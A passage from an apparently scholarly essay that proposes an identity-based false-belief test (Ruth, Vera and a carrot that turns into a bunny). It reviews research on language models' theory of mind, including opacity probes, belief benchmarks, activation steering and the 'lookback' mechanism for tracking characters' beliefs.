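Experimenters also need to control the box numbering, because in the version above the name-based record always gives the first box mentioned in the story and the toy's real location is always the last. They could have the carrot start in Box 4 and put a hat in Box 4 at the end, so that Box 4 is both the first box mentioned and the last. They also need to shuffle the numbers from one story to the next. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) takes the same approach,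 with every story written so that a model could not succeed by repeating the most recent location, copying a phrase or recognising a familiar plot.

### Stories that state who saw what

Adults watching the robot film had to work out which side of the robot the actor could see. A written story often states what a character sees. If it includes the sentence "Ruth saw Tom move the bunny to Box 2", a reader can find where Ruth last saw the bunny by looking for a sentence with her name in it. Phrases such as "without Ruth noticing" or "secretly" can also easily give away the unaware condition.

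Hu and colleagues explain that such details matter because people expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant. Everything in a written scene therefore seems to have a purpose, while someone watching the same scene can ignore most of it. In their example, a story from an existing set of tests, a hard drive has a misleading label. The word "confusingly" in front of the label may lead a reader to expect a confused character before any has appeared. That expectation leads to the wrong answer, because the computer engineer in the story has been told to ignore the label.

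*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids some of these problems with a text-based game. The rules explain that everyone in the room can see what happens there, and each story reports only who comes and goes and which objects move, so the model has to work out what each character knows. The model is a player and has to decide whether to tell a teammate something, ask for information or do neither. Ackerman also balanced the stories so that always choosing the same action would score 50%. This prevents a constant answer from looking like success, but a score of 50% doesn't show which shortcut produced it.

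The carrot story can also include both an unaware and an aware character. Before the story begins, Ruth is out of the room while Tom shows a third character, Vera, that the carrot turns into a bunny and that there are no other toys. From then on, Ruth and Vera come and go together and see the same things. Experimenters ask in separate conversations where each woman will look for the carrot. The correct answers are Box 1 for Ruth and Box 2 for Vera. Registration gives Box 2 for both, and the name-based record gives Box 1 for both.

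Every sentence about the boxes applies to both women, so none can help a reader tell them apart. The only difference between them is who watched the demonstration, and swapping their names in that scene reverses the correct answers. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) varies characters' knowledge in a similar way. In its simulations, one character asks another to open a window with a broken handle, and either one or both of them know about the handle.

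Lombardi and Lenci adopt two requirements for a test of theory of mind from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The character's state of mind must differ from the subject's own, and a simpler process must not be enough to explain success. Ruth's state of mind meets the first requirement in every version, because the reader knows that the toy is in Box 3. Neither the unaware condition nor the aware one meets the second requirement on its own, because a simple record is enough to pass each of them. Together they meet it, at least for the shortcuts in the table.

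### A substitute for time pressure

With adults, experimenters could compare first looks with spoken answers. A language model has no eye movements to measure, and its response time depends largely on the hardware and the length of the answer. If it only gives considered answers, it could succeed and still have a limited, faster method that the test never reveals.

Written reasoning offers a possible counterpart. Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers now train some models specifically to do so. A model that must answer at once has to choose its answer in a single pass through its network. A model that writes first can list the events and what Ruth saw, then refer back to these notes. By analogy, the two-systems view suggests that a model would show the pattern expected of a shortcut when it answers at once, and the pattern expected of belief when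 it reasons in writing first.

Ackerman's load experiments give some reason to take this comparison seriously. He made his stories harder by adding either irrelevant events or extra changes in what a character knew or believed. For example, someone might move an object while a teammate was outside and then move it back, which makes the teammate's belief false and then true again. Among models that answered without written reasoning, irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, but extra changes of belief made performance worse. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that the models hold these states in something like a working memory of limited capacity. Models that wrote out their reasoning also did worse with more changes of belief.

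The analogy calls for caution because a hurried adult may be using a different system from a patient one, whereas a model runs the same network whether or not it writes out its reasoning first. If its errors disappear when it writes, it may just have needed more steps. The comparison also can't be made for many models. Of those that de Haan and colleagues considered, Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off entirely. Claude made no errors on their Sally-Anne stories with or without reasoning, so a test this easy can't be used to detect a difference. Reasoning raised its score from 92% to 100% on complicated stories about what people think of one another's thoughts, and it also helped on the altered stories. However, the written steps don't always match how the model reached its answer.

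A fair comparison therefore needs a location story with as many moves and changes of belief as the carrot story. If a model without written reasoning gets the location story right but puts Ruth and Vera at the same box, a shortcut is a plausible explanation. If it gets both stories wrong, or its answers are spread across the boxes, it probably just failed to track the events.

Another possible counterpart relies on the fact that people track beliefs without being asked. Hu and colleagues note that models often need a prompt before they take mental states into account. Experimenters could ask a model to continue the story from "Ruth wanted the carrot, so she went over to" and compare its choice of box with its answer to a direct question.

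### Checking that the model understands the story

*Understanding Large Language Models* also discusses altered stories, such as one in which a bag of popcorn labeled as chocolate is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. Earlier models often said the character would expect chocolate anyway. According to research it describes, many such errors come from a poor grasp of the situation, not from a failure to represent beliefs. A model that doesn't recognize that people can see through transparent plastic will get the character's belief wrong for that reason alone.

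A model that misunderstands the carrot story can still predict Ruth correctly. If it thinks the carrot and the bunny are separate toys, it will place the carrot in Box 1 and expect Ruth to look there. Its prediction is right because it shares her mistake, as with Lucky when she doesn't know that Charly is Samantha. It will also wrongly expect Vera to look in Box 1, as would a model that keeps a name-based record of what she has seen. To distinguish the two, experimenters should ask how many toys there are (one) and where the carrot is now (Box 3). A model's error about Vera suggests a name-based record only if it answers both questions correctly.

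Experimenters should ask such questions in separate conversations, because counting the toys gives a model a hint about the identity. They should also give the same stories to people. James Strachan and colleagues found that people, too, did worse on altered stories like the one about the transparent bag than on the originals, although they did better than the models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. Readers with a full concept of belief may well confuse Ruth with Vera or forget the demonstration, so a model's error rate should be compared with theirs.

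## What errors do language models make about other people's beliefs?

No published test seems to vary only whether a character knows that two names refer to one object, as the story of Ruth, Vera and the reversible carrot does. The closest experiments test whether language models are sensitive to referential opacity. Researchers have found several other kinds of error about beliefs, and we can ask whether registration or a name-based record would produce each one.

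### Yuri Gagarin and the first person in space

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran the main experiment on opacity in 2022 and describe it in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in how they refer to someone or something:

- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space"
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos"

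The two sentences about Lao are true in the same circumstances, but the two about Gagarin may not be. Wu and colleagues imagine a woman who wants to have her neighbour Gagarin over for dinner. She thinks the earth is flat and doesn't know he has been to space. She wants to meet Gagarin but has no interest in meeting the first person in space.

They tested GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and BERT-large, which has 340 million. They generated 57,000 pairs for GPT-2-XL and 121,000 for BERT-large from templates and a list of names with matching descriptions. They kept a name and its description only if the model could already link the two, so neither model could fail just because it lacked a fact, such as that Gagarin was the first person in space.

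Wu and colleagues used a probe instead of asking the models questions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence, to see what information they carry. The researchers recorded the activations for both sentences in a pair and trained the classifier to decide from these whether the sentences were equivalent, leaving the model itself unchanged. Then they tested the classifier on new pairs. If it does well, the activations contain something that goes along with the right answer, which might be the information the researchers had in mind or a cruder clue.

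| Pairs | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Sentences with a second clause | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| – of these, equivalent pairs | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| – of these, non-equivalent pairs | 15.5% | 29.6% |

The probe could have got its perfect score on simple sentences just by detecting a verb such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined a clause with such a verb to one without, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every pair now contained both kinds of verb, so the right answer depended on which clause contained the swap. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with another description of him might. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

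The probes usually answered "equivalent", but this isn't evidence of registration, which would lead the models to treat two names for one thing as interchangeable, as Lucky does. The probe for GPT-2-XL gave this answer for 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 84.5% of the others, so its answer hardly depended on where the swap was. We would expect this if the classifier had learned nothing useful and gave mostly the same answer regardless of the pair.

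A better classifier might have found more, because the probe used activations from only one position in each sentence. When Wu and colleagues trained models on an artificial language of logical formulas, a probe on a BERT-style model rose from chance to 63.8% once it could use every position in the formula. They didn't try that probe on the English sentences. They also compared the activations for the two sentences directly, without a classifier, and found no reliable difference between pairs with verbs like "wants" and pairs without them, though they note that this doesn't show there is none.

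Results from the artificial language suggest why opacity might be hard to learn. When every symbol always had the same meaning, a probe on a GPT-2-style model judged whether two formulas were equivalent with 98.8% accuracy. When a negation could change the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%. "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" are interchangeable in most sentences, so a model that learns this also has to learn which sentences are exceptions.

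Even a perfect score on the English sentences wouldn't have ruled out a name-based record. Wu and colleagues counted every swap after a verb like "wants" as a change of meaning. This is correct as a matter of sentence meaning, but the pairs don't include information about whether the woman knows who Gagarin is. A model that always kept two names separate in its record of a person's beliefs would have given the expected answer every time.

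### Asking models directly

Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, put questions about opacity to several models, of which GPT-4 and Llama 3 did best. One question pointed out that Madrid is the capital of Spain and asked whether the one could replace the other in "Maria thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". All the models accepted the replacement, which gives "Maria thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". They also agreed to replace "the tutor of Alexander the Great" with "Socrates" in a sentence saying that perhaps Socrates was not his tutor. (Alexander's tutor was in fact Aristotle, which doesn't help the example.)

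Lucky would accept the replacement about Madrid, but a reader with a name-based record would not. However, Saba doesn't report how many times he asked each question or how he varied the wording. The question also encourages a yes, because he first states that Madrid is the capital and then asks whether the replacement is allowed. A model could agree to an incorrect replacement and still correctly predict what Maria would do. The sentence about Socrates concerns what is possible, not what anyone believes.

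Saba's third question is about belief but not about names. Saba told the models that Olga is a client and that Devon knows all clients are students, then asked what Devon knows. They answered that Devon knows Olga is a student, although nobody said he knows she is a client. Neither registration nor a name-based record explains this mistake, because Devon never encountered Olga or learned anything about her. The models treated a fact that only the reader has as something Devon knew, much as 3-year-olds expect Sally to look in the box. Saba concludes that systems of this kind will always fail at many such inferences, but a few informal questions to 2024 models can't establish that.

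I know of no test of opacity or mistaken identity on models from 2025 or 2026. A general test can contain such a case by accident. In one FANToM conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Later Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it.

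A name-based record also gives this answer. But if Collin mistakes Nina for Elena, he thinks that the woman in front of him has heard all about it. Whether he then believes that *Nina* knows depends on whether the name "Nina" is meant to express his way of thinking of her or only ours. The question has the same ambiguity that makes belief reports puzzling, and a model that noticed Collin's mistake could be marked wrong for it. The mix-up may only be a slip by whoever or whatever wrote the conversation, so this one item can't replace a proper test.

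### False beliefs about location

An error about identity is evidence of registration only if the subject gets false beliefs about location right, which many smaller models don't do reliably. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In each story, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it while the first is either present or away. The passage stops just before the last word, as in "John looks for the book in the", and they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. They varied which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model couldn't succeed by favouring the place in either position.

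In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who completed the same passages were right about 83% of the time. Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. We couldn't learn anything about registration by giving most of these models an identity test, because they don't yet reliably take into account whether someone saw an object move.

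Familiarity with the stories probably doesn't explain the successes. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose training data are public, on stories from the same set. It reports that an extensive search of those data found none of the stories.

Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which they think would plausibly do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* also reports a scale boundary in its own results and cites the evidence from the 41 models as consistent with it. Larger models are therefore better candidates for an identity test, if they first pass a matched location test.

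Trott and colleagues also found an error that none of the methods in the carrot story predicts. Models were more likely to choose the object's old location when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". The ending doesn't change whether John saw the move, so a reader who represents John's belief, Lucky, and a reader with a name-based record should each give the same answer to both. Trott and colleagues suggest that people tend to write "thinks" when the thought is uncertain or false, and that models learn this association from text.

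People make this error too. The verb shifted their answers by an amount close to the middle of the range for the 41 models, so the error can't be a sign that someone lacks the concept of belief. It's more a reason to write questions carefully. An experimenter who asks where Ruth *thinks* the carrot is has already hinted that she is wrong, so it is better to ask where she will look.

### Familiar stories with one detail changed

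GPT-4 has done well on standard false-belief stories. In Michal Kosinski's study, it solved about as many of forty newly written stories as 6-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman had already raised doubts about such results in 2023 by changing the stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Yannik Keller and Thomas Eisenmann describe many examples in which GPT-3.5 passed the original story and then failed the altered one. In the best-known example, the misleadingly labelled bag of popcorn is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. Ullman concluded that these models probably do not have a theory of mind.

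None of the methods in the carrot story would lead a model to say that the person who finds this transparent bag of popcorn expects chocolate. Someone who represents beliefs would reason that she can see the popcorn. Lucky does not treat a transparent bag as a barrier, so the popcorn is in the person's field and she registers it in the bag. A name-based record would also put "the popcorn" in the bag. A model that answers "chocolate" has therefore made an error before the step of recording a belief. It may have failed to work out what the person could see, or it may have given the usual ending to a familiar story without working anything out.

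In 2025 Pi and colleagues tested these errors by adding the missing step to the story, for instance by stating that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared. This fits their view that the models had trouble with the situation and not with belief, but the added sentence also makes the story less like the familiar one, and so less likely to prompt the usual answer. To distinguish these explanations, one could put the transparent bag in a story that doesn't resemble a false-belief test. A model that merely repeats familiar endings should have no trouble with that story.

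De Haan and colleagues found that written reasoning helps models with altered stories, and they report only two kinds of alteration on which models still got everything wrong. One of these was the story that Claude mistook for a classic false-belief task. Claude reasoned that Adu would be mistaken about where a flower was because he didn't know it had been moved. De Haan and colleagues point out that in both kinds of story, the detail that changes the answer is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. They disagree with the more obvious explanation, that Claude had seen too many false-belief tasks in training.

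In another reported case, a model answered wrongly and gave a justification, but reached the right answer when asked to explain its reasoning. The model behaved a little like an adult who looks at the wrong box and then names the right one. But its mistake was about an altered story, which Lucky would get right, so the kind of error was different.

### What someone used to believe

When Sally encounters her toy in a new place, Lucky overwrites the old location with the new one. Lucky can then say where Sally registers the toy now, but not where Sally registered it yesterday. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, found that language models have a similar difficulty.

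A language model, Llama 3 70B, generated both sides of conversations in which at least one participant changes their mind at a planned point. In one example, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can do it on the day of the dinner. On the fourth turn he learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The model being tested then answers multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before, what he believes now and when his belief changed. Each of the 5,794 questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Some questions were about desires, intentions or emotions instead of beliefs.

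| Model | State after the change | State before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 27.6% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% |

On average, the models scored 63.9% on questions about what the person thought or wanted after the change and 27.7% on questions about what the person had thought or wanted before. The two smallest models did worse than guessing on the earlier state, so they must have favored a wrong answer. In the example about Alex, one wrong option is the belief he came to hold later, so a model that always picked the latest belief would score zero on questions like this.

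This result doesn't show that the models use registrations, although it resembles Lucky's overwritten table. A name-based record, as defined for the carrot story, also keeps only what an agent *last* learned under each name, and someone with the full concept of belief might have forgotten the earlier belief. Nguyen and colleagues compare the result to well-known effects in human memory, in which new information interferes with old, and suggest that the models may be able to represent an earlier belief without being able to retrieve it.

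Other details fit registration badly. Alex's belief is about a restaurant's booking policy, but Lucky's original table can record only particular objects and their locations. The models also correctly identified when the change happened 67.5% of the time, which would be impossible for a system that kept only the latest entry. And a language model has the whole conversation as input when it answers, so unlike Lucky, it still has access to the earlier belief and only needs to use the right part of the conversation.

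The better scores on current beliefs also don't show that the models were tracking what Alex believed. His belief is true by the end of the example, so a model could answer correctly by reporting the restaurant's actual policy. The average was 44.7% on questions about what one participant wrongly assumed about the other, or what the other really believed. Nguyen and colleagues did not test people on the questions, and none of the six models is among the leading ones of 2026. They report that the difficulty persisted in their larger models, although the largest, at 40.9%, scored well above the smallest.

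The carrot story could be adapted to test for registration. If the reader knows that the carrot and the bunny are one toy, Lucky's entry changes from Box 1 to Box 2 when Ruth sees the bunny move. But if Ruth doesn't know they are the same toy, her belief about the carrot never changes, so a model that reports a change would be making Lucky's error. This test doesn't depend on remembering an earlier belief.

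### Predicting actions and explaining them

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o has one consistent way of working out what people will do from what they believe. They argue that a theory of mind must be a single set of principles that applies to different situations and can be used both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

In Muchovej and colleagues' first study, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o is told what Jason believes is in each container, what is really there, and which fruit he likes, and then predicts which container he will open. The researchers compared its answers for all 243 combinations with those of a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort, and with versions of the program that lacked one or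 more of these. GPT-4o's answers matched those of the complete program best, although in 85% of the combinations that program's answer was the box next to Jason.

The second study had the same structure in a different setting. Jason is at a film festival where he can't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Each combination of fruit and containers has an exact counterpart here, so someone who applied the same principles would make matching predictions in both settings. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings were only moderately correlated (r = .48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When it had to infer beliefs and desires from actions, its answers in the two settings were more strongly correlated for beliefs (r = .78) but hardly correlated at all for desires (r = .18).

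Neither registration nor a name-based record predicts this result. The experimenters tell GPT-4o what Jason believes, so there is nothing to track, and a reader who used either record would apply it to fruit and films alike. The result suggests that GPT-4o has no fixed procedure for combining beliefs with desires. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, though. Walking 50 steps is a small nuisance and waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a large one, so a sensible person might do the first but not the second. Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that the change from distance to time probably explains why GPT-4o agreed less well with their program in the second setting. They deliberately avoided using people as the standard, so we don't know how closely a person's answers in the two settings would match.

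The third study avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's predictions and inferences within the same setting. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason, who dislikes oranges, will walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but oranges. If it is then told that Jason dislikes oranges and walked to the basket, it should infer that he thinks the box contains only oranges. Its inferences should fit its own predictions, whether or not those predictions are right. Muchovej and colleagues tested this with a strict measure and a more lenient one, which requires only that the inferred state of mind would lead to the action according to GPT-4o's own predictions. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both settings.

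This is better evidence than the comparison between settings, but the researchers tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They read its answers from the probabilities of the next word, so it could not reason in writing first. They expect other models to have the same problem because models in general struggle to recover causes from statistical patterns, but they allow that larger ones might develop a theory of mind. GPT-4o inferred beliefs more consistently than any other mental state tested, so the study is weak evidence that it cannot infer beliefs in particular.

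### When the person asking is mistaken

Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) tested how 24 language models respond when users state false beliefs, in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. Their test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions in 13 kinds of task. James Zou, who led the work, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, but models often explain that this is a myth, or ask for clarification, without giving the number.

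GPT-4o acknowledged users' true beliefs 98.2% of the time and their false beliefs 64.4% of the time. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, acknowledged over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. According to a 2025 Nature Asia press release, when the user said "I believe that", models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, and older models were 15.5% less accurate.

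In these questions, too, the text states the believer's opinion, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A reader with a name-based record would repeat it. Lucky's original table has no place for a belief about how much of the brain people use, but that limit can't explain the errors, because it would apply to Mary's beliefs as much as to the user's. Newer models handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, whereas a system that couldn't represent false beliefs should have failed on Mary's as well as the user's.

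The difference between Mary and the user may come from how models behave in conversation. Suzgun and colleagues observe that models tended to correct the user's facts when they should have acknowledged the user's belief. Developers train models to be helpful and accurate, and correcting someone who repeats a myth is usually both. This would explain why the problem is so much worse with "I", though Suzgun and colleagues' figures don't show that this training is the cause. Zou's less charitable interpretation is that models lack a complete and consistent picture of the person they are talking to. He was surprised that models designed for reasoning still had the problem, and DeepSeek R1's score makes it hard to argue that more reasoning alone would solve it.

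Even the newer group in this study begins with models from May 2024, and the published averages don't show how the leading models of 2026 would perform. The result still suggests a problem with testing a model on a mistake about identity when the user is the one mistaken. If the user says, "I saw the bunny leave Box 1, and I believe the carrot is still in there," a model may reply that the bunny is the carrot. That reply identifies the mistake, but a scorer expecting "Box 1" would count it as a failure to understand the mistake. The mistaken person should therefore be a character in the story, not the user.

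## What do a model's internal workings show about how it stores beliefs?

A model can give the right answer about Ruth and her carrot by more than one method, so even a well-designed story leaves some doubt about which one it used. When developers publish a model's parameters, researchers can also record its activations while it reads a story, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer.

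### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor believed it.

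The probes used activations from attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's view did no better than guessing on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also steered the model. As it answered questions, they pushed its activations in the direction that the probes associated with "true for Noor, false in fact". Its score on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, and its score on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Random pushes made almost no difference.

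Steering like this could improve a model's answers about false beliefs just by making it favour answers that conflict with reality. A better measure is how often the model got both versions of a story right. That rate rose from 31% to 58% in Mistral, but only from 37% to 38% in the other steered model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, where steering seems mostly to have replaced one kind of error with another.

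*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) probed models of several sizes and found that their internal information about beliefs is fragile. Changing a prompt without changing its meaning could damage that information, although larger models and models with further training did better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fragility mainly affects other people's beliefs, and that models represent the view of an all-knowing reader fairly stably. Researchers have since applied similar probes to models that process video (*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, 2025) and traced how attention heads that matter for belief questions form during training (*Mechanist*, 2026).

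These probes can't show whether a model uses registrations. Noor's pitcher has one name throughout, so a probe for her view could succeed whether the model represented her belief, kept a registration or kept a name-based record. To distinguish these, we need to know how the model stores and retrieves the information.

### Bob, Carla and their drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a language model keeps track of characters' beliefs in some very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. If the question is what Bob believes is in the cup, the correct answer is "unknown", because nothing in the story suggests that he saw Carla fill it.

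Three of the 15 models they tried scored above 80% both on these stories and on versions that state who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They did most of their experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 95% and 92%.

As Llama processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a label for whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. The model then copies Bob's and the bottle's IDs to the activations for the word "beer", so they hold "first character, first container, first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this a character-object-state triple, where the object is the container and the state is its contents.

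To use the triple, the model performs an operation called a lookback, in which it makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, stays beside the information that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the place in the text where the model will need that information. The copies work like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket, one pinned to the coat and the other kept by its owner. An attention head matches the copies and brings the information forward.

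Answering "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" takes two lookbacks:

1. **Binding lookback.** The IDs of Bob and the bottle reach the end of the prompt as a pointer, "first character, first object". This matches the address at "beer", and the model retrieves the ID "first drink".
2. **Answer lookback.** "First drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the ID at "beer", and the model retrieves the word itself.

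If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither drink, and the model answers "unknown".

### Swapping activations between two stories

To test each step, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and copied activations from the second run into the first, at one position in the text and one layer at a time. If the copied activations hold the predicted information, the model's answer should change in a particular way.

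The answer lookback is the clearest case. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last position in the prompt.

When the activations were copied after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so it must already have retrieved the word by then. When they were copied between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The copied activations apparently held "the first drink", which in the original story is beer. That answer would be hard to explain if they had held the word "tea" at that point.

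To test the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in the second story. They then replaced the activations for "beer" and "coffee" with the activations for the same words in the other run. This changed the words' IDs but not the words themselves, and the model answered with the wrong drink.

They also changed the IDs of the characters and containers themselves. This alone did not change the answer, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model gave the other drink.

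| Layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct | What the swaps locate there |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | IDs of the characters and objects, at their own names |
| 33–38 | the triple, at each drink |
| 34–52 | ID of the correct drink, at the end of the prompt |
| 52–56 | retrieval of the drink's name |

Prakash and colleagues used 80 cases in each experiment and found the same mechanism in the other two models. A swap can succeed without revealing the model's own method if the researcher has enough freedom in choosing what to swap, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* discusses. This is less of a worry for Prakash and colleagues' result, because they got the crucial "beer" answer both by swapping all the activations at a position and by swapping a selected part.

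### When one character can see the other

In other versions, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives the added sentence its own label, the visibility ID, and uses it for a third lookback.

One test used pairs of stories that differ in whether one character can see the other. Copying the activations for the visibility sentence from one story into the other changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the activations for the question had the same effect only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both sets of activations were copied together, as we would expect if the model were matching a pointer with an address at that stage.

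It is less clear what this lookback retrieves, but early evidence from Prakash and colleagues suggests that it is Carla's ordering ID. If so, the model answers questions about Bob's belief by looking up what Carla put in the cup, without storing a triple for Bob and the cup. Suppose Bob watches Carla fill the cup with coffee and then leaves, and Carla replaces the coffee with tea. A model that only looked up Carla's entry might wrongly answer that Bob believes the cup contains tea. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because nobody in the stories refills a container.

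### Is the triple a registration?

The triple closely resembles an entry in Lucky's table, which gives the place where an agent last encountered an object.

| | Registration | Triple in the model |
|---|---|---|
| What it relates | agent, object and location, or another property | character, container and contents |
| How it arises | the agent encounters the object | the character fills the container |
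| What happens if there is none | expect no action directed at the object | answer "unknown" |
| What happens after a change | the new location replaces the old one | not tested |
| What it is used for | predicting where the agent will go | reporting what the character believes |
| Whether it depends on the object's name | no | not tested |

Some of the resemblance comes from the prompt, which specifies that a character forms a belief only by doing something or by being able to observe it. This is nearly the rule for updating Lucky's table. The experiments show how the model carries out this rule, but not whether the model would follow it without being told to.

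The main stories also contain no false beliefs. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. He is like the dominant chimpanzee that never saw the food, and predicting what that animal will do doesn't require registration. Prakash and colleagues examined false beliefs in an appendix, using the set of stories that includes Noor's. Swapping activations in those stories could change "almond milk" to "oat milk" in nearly the same layers as before. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all their experiments on those stories. They also found that the parts of the activations that carry the labels differ between the two sets of stories.

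The triple may have nothing to do with minds. Earlier studies found similar labels in models keeping track of plain descriptions, such as which cup is blue and which bowl is green. "First character, first object, first drink" could record only that Bob put beer in the bottle. The model would then answer a question about his belief by looking up what he did.

### An object or a name for it?

In these stories, the ID "second object" could refer to the cup or to the word "cup". We can't tell which because each object has only one name. If an object later appeared under another name, the model might give the new name a new ID, which would produce a name-based record. Or it might reuse the old ID, and then its triples would behave like registrations.

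An ordering ID, as Prakash and colleagues describe it, does not depend on which character the question is about. If "the carrot" and "the bunny" share an ID, they share it whether the question is about Ruth, who doesn't know that they are one toy, or Vera, who does. To answer correctly about both women, a model would need another step that accounts for what each of them knows, perhaps one like the visibility lookback.

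No later study seems to have tested this. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, note that opacity most sharply distinguishes belief from other contexts in which a sentence departs from present reality. But the belief items they describe give each object only one name. The items that come closest to using two names link an actor to the part he plays in a show, and they are not about belief.

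Their main result is that, in three models with about 3 billion parameters each, largely the same part of the activations selects between reality and a painting, between the present and the past, and between reality and someone's belief. If Superman was in Baltimore yesterday, then so was Clark Kent, but Lois can believe that Superman was there without believing that Clark Kent was. A mechanism that treats "yesterday" and "Lois believes" alike can't explain this difference by itself, so if models' answers reflect it, something else must be responsible.

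Activation swapping could show what fills the object slot. Suppose a model reads the carrot story, in which the carrot goes into Box 1 and Ruth and Vera later see the bunny move to Box 2. Experimenters ask where each woman will look for the carrot. They then run the model again, replace the ordering ID of "carrot" in the question with that of "bunny", and change nothing else.

| What the object slot holds | Ruth, before and after the swap | Vera, before and after the swap |
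|---|---|---|
| The toy | Box 2, then Box 2 | Box 2, then Box 2 |
| The name | Box 1, then Box 2 | Box 1, then Box 2 |
| The name, unless the character knows they are one toy | Box 1, then Box 2 | Box 2, then Box 2 |

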